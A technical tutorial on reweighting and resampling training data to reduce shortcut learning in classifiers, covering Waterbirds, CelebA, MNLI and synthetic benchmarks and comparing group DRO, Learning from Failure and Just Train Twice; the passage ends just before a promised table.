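# Reweighting training examples to remove shortcuts: how it works, how much data it leaves unused, and the alternatives

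## Shortcuts and the training examples that contradict them

A classifier learns from training examples labelled with their correct class. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. If nearly every training photograph of a gull has the sea behind it, the sea predicts the label "waterbird" almost as well as the gull does, and the classifier may learn to recognise the sea. It then misclassifies a gull in a field. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's apparently separate problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

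The features that define the class, such as the bird's shape, are its core features. Some papers call them intrinsic attributes and call the shortcut a bias attribute. "Bias" in this literature means a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. It doesn't have to involve unfairness, though it does when the shortcut is something like a person's gender.

### Why ordinary training learns the shortcut

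Ordinary training, formally empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's prediction for input $x_i$ moves away from the label $y_i$. Every example has equal weight. If 95 of 100 waterbirds have water behind them, a model that uses only the background already has a low loss on those 95, and only the other five push it towards using the bird itself.

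This can't be the whole explanation, because the bird's shape predicts the label at least as well as the water does. Networks also favour the shortcut because it is often easier to learn. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* by swapping the task and the shortcut. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit had that digit's own colour, then tested them on images where digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one whose training data had no such correlation. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit now as the potential shortcut, scored 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation. The equally strong correlation greatly reduced accuracy only when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn. The network trained to name the digit also learned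 the shortcut first. Its loss on examples that fitted the colour rule fell quickly to near zero, while its loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

A large network can drive its loss to zero on every training example while still relying on the shortcut, because it can memorise the exceptions one by one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argued that such networks tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. If the exceptions are few and the shortcut is a cleaner signal than the core features, that solution is to use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

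### Groups and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

The most common test bed for this problem is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and in the training set about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

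A training example is bias-aligned if the shortcut predicts its correct label, as with a waterbird on water, and bias-conflicting if the shortcut predicts a wrong one, as with a waterbird on land. The conflict ratio is the share of training examples that are bias-conflicting. A group is the set of examples with the same label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four. The counts below come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

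| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | bias-aligned |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | bias-conflicting |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | bias-conflicting |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | bias-aligned |

The conflict ratio is therefore 240 in 4,795, or 5%. A rule based only on the background would label 95% of the training set correctly but mislabel every example in both conflicting groups.

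Average accuracy conceals this kind of failure. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy if the test data had the same proportions as the training data. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

As long as the kinds of images within each group stay the same, no change in the mix of groups can push the model's overall accuracy below this number. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of landbirds on water and on land, and did the same for waterbirds. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. This average measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test data with the same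 correlations as the training set. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data where the shortcut fails.

Ordinary training on Waterbirds reaches an average accuracy of about 97% and a worst-group accuracy between about 63% and 73%. Sagawa and colleagues got 97.0% and 63.7%, Jo and colleagues list 97.3% and 62.6%, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports 97.3% and 72.6%. A more recent run in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) put the worst group at 74.1%. Training settings can greatly change worst-group accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, stopping after a single pass through the data left it at 6.7%, and a strong penalty on large weights left it at 21.3%, while the average stayed above 93%. The fair baseline for any remedy is therefore ordinary training in the same study, tuned with the same care.

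Training accuracy does not reveal the shortcut either. With standard settings, the 2019 model correctly classified every training image in all four groups, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the background is to blame. It describes a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images. When the regions a trained model normally used were blanked out, leaving mostly background, the model still classified 91% and 97% of the two aligned groups correctly, but only 30% and 35% of the two conflicting groups. When the background was blanked out instead, its worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 70.5% on the whole picture.

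Even ordinary training depends heavily on the 240 conflicting images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 74.9% with them and 33.4% without. Pretraining doesn't remove the dependence. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) fine-tunes a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, on Waterbirds and reports worst-group accuracy of 73.9% with conflicting examples in the training data and 18.7% with none. Larger pretrained models seem to be less affected. In *A^2* (2026), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 72.7% with the smallest DINOv2 model to 92.8% with the largest, which has about fifty times as many parameters.

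### The other datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the shortcut. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Ordinary training typically fails on blond men, the smallest group. Jo and colleagues report that it reaches 94.9% accuracy on average but 47.7% on the worst group.

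The conflict ratio describes CelebA badly. If the shortcut is assumed to be that women are blond, all 71,629 women with other hair colors count as bias-conflicting, and the ratio is 45%. The useful shortcut is only that men are not blond, which is right for 98% of the men in the training set. The size of the smallest group, 0.9% of the total, is a better indicator of this dataset's difficulty.

Two synthetic datasets let researchers set the conflict ratio themselves. Colored MNIST, the set of coloured digits from the swapping experiment, has 60,000 training images. Each of the ten digits is paired with a different colour, and a conflicting example has one of the other nine colours. (Jo and colleagues use a different dataset of the same name, with two classes, two colours and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so results on the two are not comparable.) Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the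 same design to 50,000 small photographs of objects in ten classes. Its shortcut is image damage, and each class is paired with a different type, such as fog, frost or pixelation. The usual conflict ratios are 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, Colored MNIST has 300 conflicting images, about 30 for each digit.

The results below for ordinary training come from Nam and colleagues, who tested on data where every combination of class and shortcut was equally common.

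| Conflict ratio | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 45.2% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 30.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 17.9% |

A model that used only the shortcut would score 10% on such a test, because the shortcut is right in ten of the hundred combinations. At the lowest ratio, the network trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10 does not score far above that. The same network design reached 80% when the training data had no correlation, so it can learn the task.

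The last two datasets are text. MNLI, also written MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote much of this kind of data, and their habits left shortcuts in it, such as a link between negation and contradiction. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that the word "never" multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86. Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups by label and the presence of negation words. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A model trained the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 82.8%, but 66.4% on the worst group.

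Word overlap is the other shortcut. If every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the label in MNLI is usually "entailment". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 are weaker evidence against the rule because they have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model could account for them with a separate shortcut about negation.

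The HANS challenge set tests whether models rely on the overlap rule. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, half of which follow the rule and half of which break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though the first sentence contains every word of the second. Four models trained on MNLI did well on MNLI's own test set but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that break the rule, where guessing would give 50%.

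Newer models do better but are still vulnerable to shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment pairs right before any remedy. Alavi reports that ordinary training on MNLI gives 59.0% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

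### What the aligned examples still contain

In all these datasets, few examples contradict the shortcut. The simplest remedy, reweighting, gives these examples more weight in training and the aligned examples less. But a larger weight doesn't add new examples, and the model may just memorise the few there are.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty as one of diversity, meaning how many different versions of a class's core features the model learns from. People write the same digit thick, narrow, tilted or scribbled. If none of the thirty conflicting examples of a digit is scribbled, the model cannot learn from them what a scribbled one looks like. The thousands of aligned examples almost certainly include some, but always in the colour that lets the model identify the digit without using its shape.

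Waterbirds has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its waterbird class includes seventeen kinds of bird, from albatrosses to puffins, but the training set has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, an average of about three per kind. Most of the training set's information about what waterbirds look like is in the 1,057 photographs with water behind the bird. A remedy has to let the model learn from the birds in those photographs without learning to rely on the water.

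## Setting the weights when the shortcut is labelled

Reweighting is simplest when the training data come with a label for the shortcut as well as for the class, because every example then belongs to a known group. The standard weight is one divided by the group's share of the training set:

$$w(y,s) = \frac{1}{P(y,s)}$$

Here $y$ is the class label, $s$ is the value of the shortcut, and $P(y,s)$ is the share of training examples that have both. A group with 1% of the data gets a weight of 100, and a group with half of the data gets a weight of 2. Only the ratios between weights affect which model fits best, so we can divide them all by the number of groups to make the average weight 1.

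### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 2,000 photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand.

| Group | Photographs | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 0.526 | 500 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 0.526 | 500 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 10 | 500 |

A rule that uses only the background, labelling everything on grass a cow and everything on sand a camel, is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs, or 95%. After weighting, it is right on 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%, which is no better than chance. A rule based on the animal's shape is right on all four groups, so it scores 100% with or without the weights.

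Real shape rules make mistakes. Suppose this one were right 90% of the time on either background. Before weighting, the background rule would be more accurate, at 95%, so ordinary training would favour it. After weighting, the shape rule would still score 90%, while the background rule would score 50%.

The weights become more extreme with more classes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for datasets like Colored MNIST, where $C$ classes are equally common and each has its own shortcut value. If $\rho$ is the share of aligned examples, an aligned example gets the weight $\frac{1}{C\rho}$ and a conflicting one gets $\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$. With two classes and $\rho = 0.95$, the weights are 0.526 and 10, as in the table above. With the ten classes of Colored MNIST and 0.5% conflicting examples, they are about 0.1 and 180, so one conflicting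 image counts as much as about 1,800 aligned ones.

### Why the weights work

Minimising a weighted loss on the training distribution $P$ amounts to minimising the ordinary loss on a different distribution, $Q$, which is $P$ multiplied by the weights. The training distribution splits into the group shares and the inputs within each group:

$$P(x,y,s) = P(y,s)\,P(x \mid y,s)$$

Multiplying by $1/P(y,s)$ cancels the first factor. With $K$ groups, what remains is

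$$Q(x,y,s) = \frac{1}{K}\,P(x \mid y,s)$$

Every group now has the same share, $1/K$. Each class is therefore equally likely at every value of the shortcut, which means that label and shortcut are independent and the shortcut alone predicts nothing. The second factor has not changed, so the photographs within each group are the same as before. The weighted loss is simply the average of the groups' average losses:

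$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

It also helps to see what the weights take away. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider two classes in which the shortcut and the core features are independent once the label is fixed. The best predictor on the training distribution then has log-odds with two separate parts:

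$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(y=1 \mid \text{core})}{P(y=0 \mid \text{core})} + \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}$$

For the cows and camels, grass adds $\log(0.95/0.05)$ to the log-odds of "cow", which multiplies the odds by 19. If an animal's shape favours "camel" by four to one but it is standing on grass, the best predictor for the unweighted data would give odds of 19 to 4 for "cow", or 83%. In the weighted data, grass is equally common behind both animals, so the last term is zero and the best predictor would favour "camel" by four to one.

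In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result. They assumed that the label and the shortcut do not cause each other, that the label affects the input only through the core features, and that a model could in principle recover those features from the input. Under these assumptions, the best predictor for data in which label and shortcut are independent uses only the core features. Its expected loss stays the same no matter how the link between label and shortcut changes at test time.

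Their weights differ slightly from the ones above:

$$u(y,s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}$$

The weights of Makar and colleagues also make label and shortcut independent, but they leave each class and each background as common as it was. The two formulas give the same weights in the cow and camel example but different weights on Waterbirds. Giving every group an equal share there requires a weight of 21.4 for each waterbird on land and 0.34 for each landbird on land, which raises waterbirds from 23% of the data to 50%. Makar and colleagues' weights are 14.7 and 0.78, and waterbirds stay at 23%. If the classes will be as unequal in use as they were in training, these weights are the more natural choice, since the model's predicted probabilities will then reflect the right class frequencies.

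A third version weights each example by $1/P(y \mid s)$, which keeps the backgrounds at their original frequencies and makes the classes equally common on each. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this version and connects it to inverse probability weighting, a standard method in causal inference for removing the influence of a confounding variable.

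All of these results assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, a few examples with large weights make the weighted loss a noisy estimate of its target. The effective sample size measures how much this reduces precision. Makar and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the model's internal representation of the input toward having the same distribution for both values of the shortcut.

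### Weighting the loss or resampling

One way to apply the weights is to multiply each example's loss by its weight. The other is to draw examples for each training batch with probability proportional to their weights. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two are equivalent in expectation.

The two methods produce very different batches, though. With the cow and camel data and batches of 32, if the loss is weighted, about one batch in five has no conflicting photographs. Most other batches have only a few, and these dominate the update. Resampling puts about 16 conflicting photographs in every batch, but it repeats the same 100 photographs and skips many of the aligned ones. On CelebA, if the number of draws equals the size of the training set and all four groups are equally likely, each blond man appears about 29 times on average,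 while more than half of the non-blond women never appear.

Do and colleagues often got better results by weighting the loss than by resampling, which they attributed to the greater diversity of the training data. They had to rescale the weights so that the largest was 10, because very large weights made training unstable. They also had to start with equal weights and move gradually to the final ones, because otherwise most training steps were tiny updates on aligned examples. Sagawa and colleagues chose resampling because an earlier study had found it more effective. LaBonte and colleagues found that the two methods behaved similarly when used to balance classes. The evidence doesn't show which method is better, and switching between them takes little work, so it is reasonable to try both.

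### Balancing classes or groups

Weighting each example by one over its class's share of the data needs no shortcut labels, but it does not generally break the link between shortcut and label. In the cow and camel data, both classes already have 1,000 photographs, so every example gets the same weight and the background rule still scores 95%.

Balancing classes can still help when the worst group belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, so class weights raise the weight of blond men by that factor relative to everyone who isn't blond. But the gain can disappear in long training runs. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned models on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of gender, religion or race as the shortcut. As training continued, both resampling and loss weighting by class gradually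 lost worst-group accuracy until they were no better than ordinary training. The researchers thought the likely cause was overfitting to the smallest group.

Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, and cutting them to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

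### Weights that follow the worst group

Inverse-frequency weights give every group the same influence, but some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

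Their algorithm keeps one weight per group and adjusts it throughout training. At each step it takes an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Over time, weight shifts from groups the model has learned to groups it keeps getting wrong. The running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

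Sagawa and colleagues compared the three approaches, tuning regularisation strength and training length for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
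| MNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights brought most of the improvement but lowered average accuracy by about two points. On MNLI, they slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group. This may be because only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, but these pairs make up half of the weighted data when the six groups are weighted equally. Sagawa and colleagues thought that weighting had overemphasised the smallest group and harmed the others.

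Better fixed weights might not exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as group DRO. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and for nonconvex losses they constructed a counterexample with two data points. One setting of the model has a loss of at most 0.6 on each point, but any choice of fixed weights leads to a setting that does well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

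Group DRO weights groups by their training loss alone, which is a poor guide to test loss for small groups because the model overfits them more. In one Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

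### How large the gains are

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether complicated methods improve on simple balancing. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network (ResNet-50) on Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained language model (BERT) on MNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table lists the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data.

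| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Resampling, equal classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Resampling, equal groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

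Both simple ways of balancing groups score within about two points of group DRO on average, and almost all of that difference comes from MNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation, the shortcut in MNLI, is too mild to call for equal groups, because it helps with only a small part of the data.

Equalizing the groups adds only 2 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with the 24 points that inverse-frequency weights added in the earlier experiments. The gain is smaller mostly because ordinary training now does better. It reaches 85.5%, plausibly because of the wider search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

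Group labels also mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, without group labels, the four-dataset average fell to 57.9% for ordinary training, 61.2% for resampling with equal groups and 65.6% for group DRO. Ordinary training reached 73.5% when it used group labels only for selection, which beat every method that used them only for training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods designed to work without group labels use them to select the final model.

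Simple balancing still performs close to the best methods in recent comparisons. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained image networks from scratch on six datasets and measured accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails. On average, ordinary training scores 71%, inverse-frequency reweighting 81%, subsampling 80% and group DRO 82%. Their own method, which retrains the last part of the network on a small balanced dataset, scores 84%, though group DRO is still the best on Waterbirds. Reweighting thus achieves about three quarters of the new method's improvement over ordinary training.

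Balancing compared even better with other methods on text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared eighteen training methods on three datasets in which the shortcut was the source of a text, such as the hospital department that wrote a clinical note. They reversed the link between source and label at test time. Average worst-group accuracy was 57% for ordinary training, 64% for resampling and 65% for subsampling. None of the more complex methods exceeded 62%, and group DRO got the same 57% as ordinary training, so its advantage over fixed weights evidently depends on the dataset. Balancing still left worst-group accuracy low on the dataset where the task was to predict patients' deaths, raising it only from 37% to 47%.

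Inverse-frequency weights are a practical place to start. It takes only a few lines of code to count the groups, compute the weights and pass them to the loss function or the sampler, and the network's architecture stays the same. Anyone can also check which distribution the weighted data represent and whether it is the one that matters. For language models, Matton and colleagues treat fine-tuning on data in which shortcut and label are balanced as the gold standard. Their own method, which needs no retraining, often performs nearly as well.

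### What the weights require

The formula fails if a group is empty, because the weight would be one divided by zero. If the training set had no camels on grass, every animal on grass would be a cow, and no weights could change that. Makar et al. and Matton et al. both explicitly assume that every combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training distribution.

A few examples in each group satisfy the formula but may not be enough in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, using 800 training images with only eight in each conflicting group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3% on synthetic images of coloured squares, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% on CelebA hair colour. On a smile-detection task with a watermark as the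 shortcut, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Model selection was also unreliable because the validation set had two images per conflicting group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Correcting for several shortcuts at once divides the data into more and smaller groups. With two classes, one yes-or-no shortcut gives four groups, three give 16 and ten give 2,048, many of which will be tiny or empty. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this among the basic limits of methods that rely on groups, along with the problem that the few examples in a small group poorly cover that group's variety. A continuous shortcut, such as the level of air pollution where a patient lives, has no natural groups. Tan and colleagues consider it an open question how to handle this case.

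The labels are often the largest obstacle, because someone has to know what the shortcut is and record its value for every training example. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the labelling with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups images by the regions a trained model relied on. It recovered the brightness of a plain background almost perfectly. It produced no usable labels for gender in CelebA, and on some of the other datasets its accuracy was as low as 20% on the small groups, where errors in the weights do the most damage.

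## Setting the weights when the shortcut is not labelled

The inverse-frequency formula needs the number of examples in each group, which is unknown when training examples have no shortcut labels. Most methods therefore start by training an auxiliary model, called the biased model, to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. This model classifies bias-aligned examples correctly and bias-conflicting ones incorrectly, so its losses can be used in place of the missing labels. A second model, called the debiased model, is then trained with more weight on the examples where the biased model's loss is high.

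### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues built their method, Learning from Failure, on their finding that networks learn the shortcut first. It trains the two networks side by side on the same batches. The biased network minimises generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. The gradients of the two losses differ by a single factor:

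$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

With $q = 0.7$, an example keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient if the network gives its correct label a probability of 90%, but only 4% if that probability is 1%. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on examples that the network gets wrong, and GCE removes most of that gradient. The network therefore keeps refining the rule it found first and learns little from the exceptions.

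The debiased network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but with each example's loss multiplied by a relative difficulty score:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_b}{\mathrm{CE}_b + \mathrm{CE}_d}$$

$\mathrm{CE}_b$ and $\mathrm{CE}_d$ are the example's losses under the biased and the debiased network. The score is between 0 and 1. It is near 1 if only the biased network has a high loss on the example, and near 0 if only the debiased one does.

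Suppose the biased network has a loss of 3.0 on a conflicting example and 0.05 on an aligned one, so it gives the correct labels probabilities of 5% and 95%. The debiased network still gives both correct labels a probability of about 50%, which is a loss of 0.7. The weights are then 3.0/3.7 = 0.81 and 0.05/0.75 = 0.07, so the conflicting example counts about twelve times as much. But at a conflict ratio of 1%, there are 99 aligned examples for each conflicting one, so the aligned examples still hold about 89% of the total weight. With equal group weights on the ten-class Colored MNIST, they would hold 10%.

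The aligned examples' share of the weight depends heavily on how confident the biased network becomes. If its loss on them fell to 0.001 and nothing else changed, their share would drop from 89% to 15%.

Nam and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with group DRO, which uses the shortcut labels. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut and the class are unrelated.

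| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

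Group DRO aims at the worst group, but this test measures the average over all groups, which helps explain how a method without group labels could beat it. On CelebA hair colour, group DRO was slightly ahead on the same measure, at 85.4% against 84.2%.

Accuracy without the colour correlation is 96.4%, and at a conflict ratio of 1% Learning from Failure recovers only about half of the accuracy lost to that correlation. The debiased network scored about 80% on both aligned and conflicting images, whereas the ordinary network scored 100% on aligned images and about 50% on conflicting ones.

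### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* is a simpler method that does the two steps one after the other. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and lists every training example the model misclassifies. It then trains a new model on a dataset in which each listed example appears, say, 50 times and every other example once. The number of repeats and the length of the first stage are tunable.

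The table compares the methods' worst-group accuracy, as reported in *Just Train Twice*.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy is 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

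The list of errors is a crude guide to the conflicting examples. On Waterbirds it includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5% recall), but they make up only 19.1% of the list (its precision for that group). The reported rates imply a list of about 257 images. Roughly 136 of these are bias-aligned images of waterbirds on water. The list includes only about 69 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water, the other conflicting group.

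Removing the aligned waterbirds from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class and need extra weight on any background. Swapping every listed image for a random one from the same group hardly changed accuracy, which was 86.0%. On Waterbirds, accuracy evidently depends on how much weight each group receives, not on which images within a group the first model gets wrong.

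If the first stage is too short, the model makes errors of every kind, and if it is too long, the model memorises the conflicting examples and makes hardly any errors. On Waterbirds the good range was 40 to 60 passes through the data.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that such a window exists for a two-layer network. In the first training steps, the shortcut's contribution to the network's output grows in proportion to the product of two factors, the square of its strength in the input and the difference between the two classes in how many examples have it. For the core features of a class, the second factor is the size of the class. In the cow and camel data from the previous section, grass appears behind 950 cows and 50 camels, a difference of 900, and there are 1,000 cows. If grass were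 twice as strong a signal as the cow's shape, its contribution would grow 3.6 times as fast. The network's outputs for cows on grass would then move towards the correct label faster than its outputs for cows on sand, and for a while the outputs would separate the two groups.

On Waterbirds, refreshing the list of errors every 10 passes as the second model learned lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, while refreshing it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. A method that constantly shifts weight to the examples with the highest current loss reached only 75.9%. The set it emphasised kept changing and at times contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

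Both methods still need some group labels to choose good settings. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and 44.1% for Learning from Failure, both worse than ordinary training. The labelled set can be small, since Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but it reached only 76.0% with half as many.

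### Weights from the biased model's confidence

Work on text often uses the biased model's probabilities directly. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, obtained a biased model by training a copy of the main model for several passes on a small random sample. The repeated passes over few examples also made the model confident, which the weights require. It then scored the rest of the training set, which it had never seen and so could not have memorised. To check that such a model would learn shortcuts, they added an artificial one to MNLI by attaching to some sentences a number that usually matched the label. Early in training, the language model BERT scored 100% on test sentences where the number was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

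If $p_b$ is the probability that the biased model gives to an example's correct label, the simplest weight is $1 - p_b$. The main model's loss on the example becomes

$$-(1-p_b)\,\log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the main model's own probability for the correct label. An alternative, called product of experts, combines the two models during training. It multiplies their probabilities for each class $k$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

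$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_{d,k}\;p_{b,k}}{\sum_j p_{d,j}\;p_{b,j}}$$

The loss is $-\log \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Training updates only the main model's parameters, and the main model is used alone at test time.

The two methods look different, but their gradients show the same effect. The gradient with respect to the main model's raw score for the correct class measures how strongly an example pushes the model:

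$$\text{ordinary: } -(1-p_d) \qquad \text{weighted: } -(1-p_b)(1-p_d) \qquad \text{product: } -(1-\hat p_y)$$

As $p_b$ approaches 1, so does $\hat p_y$, and both modified gradients shrink to zero, so the main model learns nothing from an example that the biased model solves with full confidence. The table gives the size of the gradients in three cases with two classes.

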